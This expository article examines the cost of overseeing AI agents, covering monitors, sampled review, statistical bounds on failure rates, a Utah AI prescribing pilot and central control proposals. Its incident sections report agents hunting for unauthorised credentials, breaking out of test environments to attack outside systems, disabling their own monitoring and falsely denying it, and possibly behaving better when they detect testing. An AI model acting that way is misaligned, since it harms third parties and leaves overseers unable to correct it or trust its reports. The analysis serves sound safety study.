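# The Ongoing Cost of Overseeing Advanced AI, and Proposals for Central Control of Superhuman Capabilities

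## What overseeing an AI system involves, and what central control would mean

AI oversight is the work of watching, checking and, where needed, stopping or correcting what an artificial intelligence system does. It matters most for AI agents. A chatbot answers one question at a time and leaves any action to its user, whereas an agent carries out many-step tasks itself by running code, editing files or sending messages. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as pursuing complex goals over time with only limited or intermittent human oversight. People use agents to save their own attention, but overseeing an agent uses up some of the attention saved. The paper warns that this burden can undermine the case for having an agent at all.

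Central control of AI concerns who may build or use the most capable systems, which is decided before oversight begins. Proposals for central control would let a single body make that decision or veto it. The cost of oversight connects the two subjects, because a developer that skimps on oversight may get ahead of one that pays for it.

### What the strongest systems can do

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by the autumn of 2026 agents working under human direction could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Without help, agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, according to the company's November figure, cited by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Within that average, they succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs (the long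 computations in which a model learns) but only about 25% of the time at complex coding for inference (the running of a finished model).

The hours in such figures measure a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by an organisation that tests AI models. So a person who wants to follow a day's worth of agent work as it happens may have only an hour or two to read it. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so claims about agents doing several days' work rest more on companies' internal records than on public measurements.

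Superhuman capability means performance beyond the best human experts in a field. In mathematics, for example, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in the plane that had been unresolved since Paul Erdős proposed it in 1946. In software security, Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, was the first model the company had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a model earns that rating if it can break into well-defended systems without human help by finding and exploiting serious weaknesses. A model can be superhuman in one field and unreliable in another, so the term describes individual capabilities better than whole systems.

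### One agent and a day's work

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to replace the software the shop uses to store its orders, a job that would take her a working day. The agent reads the existing code, makes a plan, edits forty files and runs the tests. One test needs a database password that the agent doesn't have. The agent gets past this problem somehow, finishes the job, and submits its changes to be added to the shop's live code.

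The developer could insist on approving each action before it happens. Claude Code, the coding agent of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, used to work this way by default. In August 2026 the company began moving most individual and team subscribers to a default in which a monitor approves actions instead. A monitor is an automated system, often another AI model, that checks an AI system's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search without the monitor's approval because these actions change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo the edits later. Shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and anything outside the folder go to the monitor unless a narrow rule already allows them.

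In the shop's case, the forty edits would pass unchecked, and the first problem would come at the password. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. The monitor is meant to block this, since those credentials might belong to a different task. The agent then looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and refers the matter to the developer.

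Checking an AI system's actions one at a time can miss problems, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence does something the user would have refused. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI encountered this problem with a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The company paused internal access and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far. If the model seems to be working around a limit the user has set, the monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue.

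People step in during a run as well. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, experienced users stop approving each step but interrupt more often when something looks odd. Among OpenAI's researchers, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That count includes both redirecting an agent that is off track and stopping one that is about to do damage, so it is a better measure of the labour involved than of the danger.

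Finally, the developer can check the work after it is finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends a version called batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. This is easier for a tired reader than a stream of separate requests, but it comes too late to prevent some harms. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives bank fraud as a case where a late check is tolerable, because a bank that spots a bad payment soon enough can reverse it. The shop can likewise restore forty badly edited files, but it can't recall customer records that the agent has posted on a public site. Gardhouse and her co-authors point out that any rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. An emergency stop has a different weakness, because someone must specify in advance which events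 should trigger it.

Writers define "control" and "oversight" differently. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures that act before or during a run, and "oversight" mainly for later review and for governance. Mitchell and her co-authors use "oversight" more broadly, to cover monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding. The broad sense is more useful for counting costs, because the same person may spend an hour on any of these tasks.

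### Watching everything, or only a share

Continuous supervision means overseeing every action for as long as the system runs. Sampled review means checking a chosen share of actions or outputs. If a reviewer reads a random 5% of actions and recognises every bad one she reads, she has a 95% chance of missing a single bad action. If the agent makes the same mistake ten times, the chance that she misses all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. At a hundred repetitions it is under 1%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover behaviour an agent repeats, but a poor defence against a single irreversible act.

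Large developers combine the two. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which lightweight detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computation, and which can page human staff. The software supervises continuously and selects the sample that people see. That sample can be very small. An earlier OpenAI monitor, which reviewed the company's internal coding runs after the fact, covered tens of millions of runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. At that ratio human review is feasible, but its effectiveness depends on which runs the monitor passes on.

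Some uses of AI need neither oversight nor control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a text-adventure game in which an AI model makes up the story, but they add that developers find it easy to call their products harmless without thinking it through.

### What oversight costs

The first burden people notice is the time reviewers spend. Permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless. Anthropic also suspects that many users click without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. Those users would be spending time on approvals that give them little protection.

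Monitors use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much as the models it monitors, though this varies widely between kinds of work.

Oversight also causes delays, which vary widely in length. When OpenAI's monitor raises a highest-priority alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Far longer delays followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It spent part of that time building stronger barriers around the models, so the delays were not due only to monitoring.

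A monitor also blocks some harmless actions by mistake. Anthropic tested its monitor on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. The full system wrongly stopped 0.4% of the harmless ones, while its quick first filter alone would have stopped 8.5%. A wrongly blocked agent usually loses one attempt and finds another way. Anthropic achieved the low rate by letting more of the dangerous actions through, and any monitor involves some version of that tradeoff.

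The last burden of oversight is the work it prevents, which is hard to see because it never happens. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might be dangerous enough to need special security, and confined it to its best-protected research environments. In the following week the number of processors assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of that capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the company lost some use of its strongest model but very little use of its hardware.

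Reducing one of these costs can increase another. Replacing a human approver with a monitor saves reading time but uses computing power, and making the monitor stricter lowers risk but wrongly blocks more actions. The total matters relative to the direct cost, which is what the task costs when people do it without the AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has approached this comparison through the price of human feedback.

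### Three forms of central control

"Central control" covers three different arrangements. In one, a single body has the exclusive right to develop AI above a set level. It employs the researchers, owns the computers and pays for the oversight. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, through which the United States government built the first atomic bombs.

In another form of central control, a single body licenses others to do the work. Companies keep building and competing, but none may pass the set level without a licence, which can carry conditions such as a minimum of oversight. Medicines agencies don't make drugs, but in the same way, no company may sell a new one without their approval. A body with exclusive power either to develop these systems or to permit others to do so is a single authority.

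The weakest arrangement gives a body only the power to refuse. A body or person whose refusal is enough to stop a development or use is a veto point, and there can be several. For example, a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution but can't pass one alone. A veto-holder has no formal power to set terms, but it can often influence them by threatening to refuse.

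The arrangements differ in what happens if the central body does nothing. With a sole developer or a licensing body, no work above the set level goes ahead, but with a bare veto, all of it does. They also differ in the expertise they require. A sole developer needs the best engineers in the field, and a licensing body must be able to judge other people's safeguards, but a veto-holder can refuse work out of caution alone.

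Ordinary regulation is not central control, because it binds many developers at once and leaves each to make its own decisions within the rules. OpenAI, for example, has asked the US Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what a model can do, and wants compatible approaches abroad. Such rules would become central control only if a developer had to wait for one body's approval before going ahead.

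### From the cost of oversight to the question of who decides

Suppose two developers each have 120 units of computing power. By OpenAI's estimate of the overhead, the one that monitors everything uses 20 units for monitoring and has 100 left for other work. The other skips monitoring, so it can use all 120. It keeps all of that gain, but a failure can harm someone else, as happened with Hugging Face.

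The law doesn't yet close this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can override or stop them, but Gardhouse and her co-authors find that the firms using those systems have no clear duty to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

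It is harder to say how strongly the temptation affects companies in practice. OpenAI took on the cost of its monitoring in August 2026, while preparing for a stock market listing, and said it would not pass the cost on to customers. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were solid enough that it had no need to slow down. If that was right, Anthropic had cut nothing, even though its position looks like that of a competitor declining to match a costly precaution. According to The Next Web, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort was genuine and said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted. Both companies have also signed a letter urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development, which is a natural request from firms that doubt they can slow down alone.

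Some people conclude that competitors should not make the decision. In its 2017 strategy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, was looking for a way to end the period in which any one of many AI projects could cause a catastrophe. A sole developer would have no competitors, and a licensing body could require the same oversight from every developer. Neither arrangement would reduce the money or time that oversight takes, and a sole developer short of either could still decide to do less of it.

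## When a capable AI system can be left unwatched

Oversight would be a much smaller burden if it were temporary. A firm could check every action of a new agent for a three-month probation period and then stop, rather than paying for checks for as long as the agent runs. Hospitals already supervise junior doctors this way, with a consultant who watches closely at first, then less closely, and eventually lets them work alone.

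Four conditions should hold before an AI system is left unwatched. It should fail rarely enough for the job it is doing. Both the system and its circumstances should stay as they were when it proved dependable. People should be able to reverse its errors, since without a watcher they will find those errors late. And the system should accept correction, so that people who have stopped watching can change its instructions, switch it off or start watching again.

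An AI system that is weak in one respect can still be left unwatched if it is strong enough in another. Phone keyboards guess the wrong word many times a day, but nobody supervises them because users see the mistakes and delete them. Resistance to correction is harder to make up for, because it prevents a system's owners from acting on anything they later learn about its errors.

### What a clean record can prove

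The usual argument for stopping is a record: the system has done the job many times and nobody has seen it fail. Suppose that each run has the same chance p of failure, and that the runs are independent, so one outcome tells nothing about the next. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the harder it becomes to explain a clean record as luck. The conventional cut-off is the value of p at which luck would produce the record only 5% of the time:

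(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the equation becomes

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a system that completes n independent runs without failure has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 runs, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. An agent that completes thirty runs an hour, day and night, would take nearly fourteen months to do that many.

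The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. Turning that into a probability that the system is safe requires a starting belief about it. If someone starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the bound hardly changes, and the chance that the next run fails is 1/(n + 2). Someone who starts out trusting the system more gets a lower number from the same record only because of that trust.

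One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3. A developer who sees one failure in 300,000 runs can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 63,000, and needs about 174,000 more runs without a failure to lower that limit to 1 in 100,000.

The formula also holds only if the reviewer recognises every failure. If she recognises only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n and the developer needs 600,000 runs. Checking a random tenth of the runs saves most of the review work but makes the bound ten times as high, because only the checked runs count towards n.

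### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a gradual reduction in physician supervision of medical AI. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

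If the physician had found no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three would put the error rate below 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the bound would be 0.6%. These bounds are loose. A system with an error rate just under 0.6% could get through the first 500 cases without an error and then give nearly 60 of the next 10,000 patients the wrong prescription.

Such numbers are tolerable because of the kind of drug involved. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only topical treatments. A patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it and recover. Isotretinoin, a pill for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects, and no sensible regulator would accept a 0.6% bound on errors in prescribing it. The case for loosening review after 500 patients therefore depends much more on the errors being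 reversible than on the system's record.

Utah has also used a contract to keep the circumstances from changing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its exemption for services outside the agreed proposal, and requires every party to approve any amendment in writing and sign it. The company therefore can't add riskier drugs just because the creams went well. The agreement lasts twelve months unless the parties extend it. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service, which gives the company a reason to keep checking after the required review decreases.

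Unlike the first 500 reviews, the weekly sample is meant to detect changes. Suppose the physician reads 20 prescriptions a week and a software update pushes the error rate up to 5%. She has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week and about a 95% chance within three weeks. If the rate rises only to 0.6%, reaching that 95% chance would take about 25 weeks. A sample of that size can quickly reveal a large rise in errors, but a small one could go unnoticed for half the pilot.

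Unusual patients are a harder problem. If one patient in 1,000 has an allergy that the system always overlooks, there is about a 61% chance (0.999^500) that none of the first 500 patients has it. The system would therefore probably finish both early stages with a clean record.

### When conditions change

The rule of three applies to future runs only if they resemble the past ones. Failure rates can differ widely between settings, as Anthropic's experience with security tests shows. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

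Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the fourth incident turned up there in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no other case as severe.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that average is a poor guide to risk because all four came from exercises built by the same outside partner. The millions of transcripts from other settings reveal little about the risk in those exercises. The count also depends on how thorough the search was, and the search missed one incident.

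A much smaller test gave a very different rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 43 times with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures cover different models and different degrees of harm, so their ratio means little. Still, a prediction of the AISI result based on the large scan would have been wrong by many orders of magnitude.

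New versions cause the same problem. If a developer replaces the model underneath an agent every few months, the 300,000 clean runs came from a system that no longer exists. They are still some evidence, since successive models usually share much of their training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, relies in part on experience with earlier models, but lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Some harmful behaviour may also not appear until a model is capable enough to succeed at it, in which case its predecessors' clean runs could not have revealed it.

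### When the system can tell that nobody is checking

A supervised record contains only runs that somebody checked. If a system fails at one rate when it detects supervision and at another when it doesn't, the record bounds only the first rate. After ten million clean supervised runs, the unsupervised rate could still be anywhere between zero and one, and more supervised runs wouldn't narrow that range.

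Anthropic lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among its models' limitations. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up work on the British incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training would mean that the newer models need less watching, but if they behaved better because they recognised the test, it no longer measures what AISI wanted to know. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra raises the same difficulty about published safety scores in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), where she writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks.

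The best available answer is to make the checks unpredictable. If reviewers randomly select real work after the system has finished it, and the system cannot guess which work they will pick, it can't behave well only when it will be checked. Reviewers can then use the sample to draw conclusions about all of the work. Utah's weekly sample could be unpredictable in this way, but a formal examination before release usually isn't.

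Random checking can't prevent a one-off irreversible act. Reviewers also have to recognise misconduct, and models are writing out less of the reasoning that might reveal it. Random checks of real work are probably good enough for a system whose designers have no particular reason to suspect hidden aims, but they are not enough for a system that may be concealing its aims.

### Relaxing supervision in stages

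OpenAI has long defended learning from gradual release. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it writes that it doesn't assume it can predict every future problem from theory, so it tests systems in the real world behind several layers of safeguards. On this view, supervision can loosen as experience accumulates. The hospital and the Utah pilot rely on the same reasoning.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, by the philosopher Kevin Baum, Kiener and two colleagues (2026), gives a more detailed version that begins with a dilemma. Reviewing an agent's actions one by one defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing broad patterns is too coarse to prevent harms that build up over many small steps. The paper gives the example of a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She might as well answer the mail herself if she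 has to approve each reply, but if she reads a monthly summary instead, she could learn too late that the agent has been discussing unpublished work with journalists.

They propose doing most of the oversight before and after the agent acts. The head of the group writes down rules, values and constraints in advance, along with escalation conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent then works alone within these limits. Afterwards she inspects its logs and justifications and revises the rules for the next round. The scheme draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. Baum and colleagues argue that as automation increases, the useful work shifts from monitoring to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

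This is a good description of how an organisation could stop watching every action. Some oversight remains, since a person must still step in during the run when an escalation condition is met, and Baum and his co-authors don't claim otherwise. The work shifts to writing rules and reading logs, and there may be much less of it. Like an emergency stop, the scheme depends on somebody thinking of the right conditions. Their example is a car that brakes and merges perfectly in response to traffic but doesn't follow its owner's overall plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A human secretary learns such broader purposes from colleagues and conversation, but someone has to spell them out for an AI agent, and acting against a purpose that nobody wrote down won't trigger an escalation.

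### The case for watching indefinitely

Opponents of relaxing oversight say that the worst failures are rare and new, so a period without them proves little. An ordinary mistake that costs $100 and happens once in 1,000 runs has an expected cost of 10 cents a run, which a few thousand runs are enough to measure. A disaster that costs $10 billion and happens once in 100 billion runs has the same expected cost. But by the rule of three, a developer would need 300 billion clean runs to claim a rate that low, and no developer will collect that many before deciding how closely to watch a system.

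But this does not justify watching everything forever. Nobody accepts nuclear reactors or airliners on their safety records alone. Engineers also analyse how each part could fail, add barriers that fail independently, and investigate near misses. The same approach to an AI agent would prevent it from taking the most dangerous actions, or require a person to approve them, and use lighter checks for the rest.

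People are also bad at watching for rare events because approval fatigue sets in. The rarity of the worst cases therefore supports permanent checks on a short list of irreversible actions more than it supports having a person read every step.

The list is hard to write because a capable agent may reach an irreversible result through a series of reversible steps, or by a route the list's writers never considered. This problem grows as agents become more capable, and it has led some researchers to conclude that barriers are the wrong place to begin.

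### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that a system is badly designed if it is safe only because someone is watching it. He developed the idea on Arbital, a now-closed website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that sufficiently advanced AI should be designed so that the system and its human operators never come into conflict.

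If engineers don't want an AI system to use the internet, Yudkowsky advises them to start by building one that wouldn't try to, even if it had access. He objects that if they rely on cutting its connection, the system may be searching for other ways to get online, and the safeguard works only if it finds none. The engineers can block every route they have thought of, but a more capable system may consider others, and they could never be confident that none exists.

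The engineers should still cut the connection, as a fallback. The page compares this to the concrete shell of a nuclear power station, which would contain a meltdown even though nobody plans to have one. If an AI system ever did test its barrier, the engineers should be surprised and look for the assumption that had failed. A related test on Arbital is whether the system would produce disastrous outcomes if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful. If it would, only its lack of power is preventing those outcomes.

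The principle makes the fourth condition, acceptance of correction, more demanding. Besides having a working shutdown button, the system must want the button to exist and want its setting to reflect what the operators decide. It must also leave that decision to the operators, without steering them towards or away from pressing the button.

Simple attempts to build an AI that doesn't resist being switched off go wrong. An AI can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to stay on. If its designers reward it just for having a shutdown button, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to change what people want. Designers could try to keep it from thinking about the button, but a system that models the world accurately will tend to discover it. The Arbital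 page calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

The principle is persuasive about the order of priorities, but it is incomplete as a guide to when watching can stop, because it gives an outsider no way to recognise a system that meets it. A cooperative system and a patient, deceptive one could look the same, which brings back the problem of the supervised record. Yudkowsky would keep the barriers anyway, so even if such a system were built, oversight would continue in a different role.

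The principle may also be stricter than safety requires. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares that systems with strange, inhuman motives might still behave well enough. He notes that image classifiers process pictures differently from people, and that some doctored images fool them but wouldn't fool a person, yet they can still be reliable enough for practical use. But he thinks it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down chances to seize power. The classifier comparison is reassuring mainly for systems whose errors are small and scattered, since a classifier doesn't look for situations where its errors would benefit it.

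### What reviewers and developers found in 2026

Two disclosures from October 2026 bear on how close current systems are to being safe to leave unwatched. One concerns Anthropic's assessment of its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers or users did not intend. METR, the testing organisation, then reviewed the argument for the new rating.

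In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models' behaviour, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

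The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed during the company's review.

METR's reason matters more here than its rating. A system that is safe because it can't do much harm may be fit to leave unwatched today, but that assurance ends when a more capable model replaces it. Assurance based on the system's aims might carry over, but METR did not find enough evidence to support it. Models may also not stay this limited for long. In November METR published a companion study of a different danger, AI systems that speed up AI research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic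 risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The other disclosure came from OpenAI. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. By then, METR's president, Chris Painter, had described the company's July attack on Hugging Face as part of industry-wide patterns in his testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents (2026). On October 20 OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In both, an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done it.

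OpenAI suggested that the cause might be "benign", an agent pursuing its task too hard, but said it had no satisfying explanation. A benign cause would be reassuring about the agents' aims but less so about leaving them unwatched, because an agent that treats its monitor as an obstacle has failed to accept correction, whatever its motive. In Yudkowsky's terms, such an agent is already in conflict with its operators. Two cases don't show how common the behaviour is, and OpenAI did find them, so some of its checks were working.

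Weakened monitoring also damages the evidence that would justify less monitoring. Suppose a log shows 300,000 clean runs, but the monitor was off for a tenth of them. If the unmonitored runs were otherwise typical, the developer still has 270,000 useful runs and can claim a failure rate below 1 in 90,000. But if the agent switched the monitor off only when it was about to do something forbidden, the clean log can't support any limit on the failure rate. To use runs as evidence for relaxing supervision, a developer needs a record that the agent can't alter, and has to treat any gap in it as a possible failure.

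### Aligned, and still beyond control

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a system with the right aims would be safe to leave alone. OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman questioned that assumption at the end of November 2026. Their *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Even with perfectly aligned AI, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

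The power to stop an AI system is useful only to people who can tell when to use it. This weakens one reply to the worry, which is that it contradicts itself because a perfectly aligned system would accept correction and so remain under human control. If such a system ran a country's electricity grid by methods no engineer could follow, the engineers could shut it down, but they would have no grounds for deciding whether to. After some years, they might also be unable to run the grid without it.

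The reply is somewhat persuasive against the strongest reading of OpenAI's sentence. People routinely rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, judging them by their results, getting second opinions and asking for explanations. An aligned system would presumably help with all of these and warn the engineers before they became dependent on it. But how useful that help is depends on whether people can confirm that the system is aligned, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that they can't yet do so even for much weaker models.

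OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people in ability, instead of relying on trust in the system. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, though OpenAI has not said where to set it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This would add a fifth condition to the four at the start: people must still understand enough of the system's work to know when to intervene. A prescription for acne cream easily meets that condition because any physician can read it and judge whether it was right.

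## The break-even between supervising an AI and doing the work directly

An AI system that needs supervision can still be worth using if supervising it costs less than doing the work directly. The break-even is the point at which the two options have the same expected cost. It depends mostly on how much damage an unnoticed failure would do.

### The cost of a reviewed run

Suppose an accounting firm wants an AI agent to prepare tax returns. An accountant can do a return for $400, which is the direct cost. The agent does it for $5, and the accountant can review the result for $100. The agent gets one return in ten wrong (p = 0.1). The accountant catches 80% of the wrong returns (q = 0.8) and redoes each of those by hand for another $400. A wrong return that the accountant misses causes harm H, which includes losses to the firm, the client and anyone else.

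The expected cost of a reviewed return has four parts:

run + review + (p × q × rework) + (p × (1 − q) × H)

With these numbers, the total cost when the work is reviewed is 5 + 100 + 32 + 0.02H, or 137 + 0.02H. Without review, every failure gets through, so the cost is 5 + 0.1H. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same components but counts the harm separately, as a loss from failure.

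Skipping review is cheapest when H is below $1,650. Between $1,650 and $13,150, the firm should review every return, and above $13,150 the accountant should do the work directly.

| Harm from a missed failure | Agent, no review | Agent, full review | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $105 | $157 | $400 |
| $5,000 | $505 | $237 | $400 |
| $20,000 | $2,005 | $537 | $400 |

The lower threshold is $1,650, the cost of finding and redoing one bad return. The accountant has to review 12.5 returns on average to find a bad one, which costs $1,250, and redoing it costs $400. Without review, the agent would stop being worth using at H = $3,950, so between $3,950 and $13,150 it is worth using only if its work is reviewed. If a review cost more than about $284, it would not be worthwhile at any level of harm, and the firm would use the agent unchecked for low-stakes returns and give the rest to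 the accountant.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation for OpenAI in *GDPval*, using real professional tasks from 44 occupations. In their figures, which Lijo (2026) reworks in *Counting the Bandages*, an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other tasks from scratch, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast as before. If no draft needed repair, it would go 3.56 times as fast. Better models can bring the speedup closer to that limit but can barely raise the limit, because nearly all the remaining time is review.

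The calculation leaves out the time that organisations spend reviewing human work, which makes the AI's advantage look smaller than it is.

### People make mistakes too

The tax example assumes that the accountant never makes an error, which makes direct work look more reliable than it is. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that Lijo reanalyses, management consultants working without AI solved a business problem correctly 84.5% of the time.

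Suppose the accountant gets a share e of returns wrong, including the ones redone after a failed review. Direct work then costs 400 + eH, and a reviewed return costs 137 + (0.02 + 0.08e)H. At e = 1%, the value of H above which the accountant should take over rises from $13,150 to about $24,400. At 2% it rises to about $164,000, and above roughly 2.2% it disappears, because the agent and its reviewer together let fewer bad returns through than the accountant working alone and also cost less.

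A firm could have a colleague check the accountant's work too. With an error rate of 5% and a reviewer on the same terms as before, direct work becomes cheaper again above about $31,600. A fair comparison therefore uses the error rate of the human process the firm would actually follow, including any checks.

The consultants' results also give a break-even point based on real data. The researchers had chosen a task that looked ordinary but GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some advice on using it finished 11.5 minutes sooner but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Lijo divides the time saved by the increase in the error rate and finds that using the AI was worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time, which is rarely possible once the answer has reached a client.

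### When the agent gets better

As the agent's failure rate falls, each review catches fewer failures while still costing $100. Review stops paying when p falls below

review / (q × (H − rework))

If a missed failure does $10,000 of harm, the break-even failure rate is about 1.3%. By the rule of three, the firm would need to review around 230 returns without finding a failure before it could claim a rate that low.

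Reviewers can also vary how thoroughly they check, which Lijo models as a search that finds faults quickly at first and then more slowly. In his example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. The optimal review time is about 16 minutes for a draft from a model that is wrong 20% of the time, and about four minutes if the model is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with a fault. A better model saves the reviewer time, but the share of faulty drafts that go out doesn't fall until the model's own error rate drops below 0.85% and checking stops. That exact result depends on the assumed shape of the search, and Lijo shows that it fails under some other shapes.

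Misjudging the failure rate wastes time, especially when the reviewer trusts the model too much. With the same numbers, a reviewer who thinks a model is ten times as reliable as it is can save about 12 minutes on a draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted.

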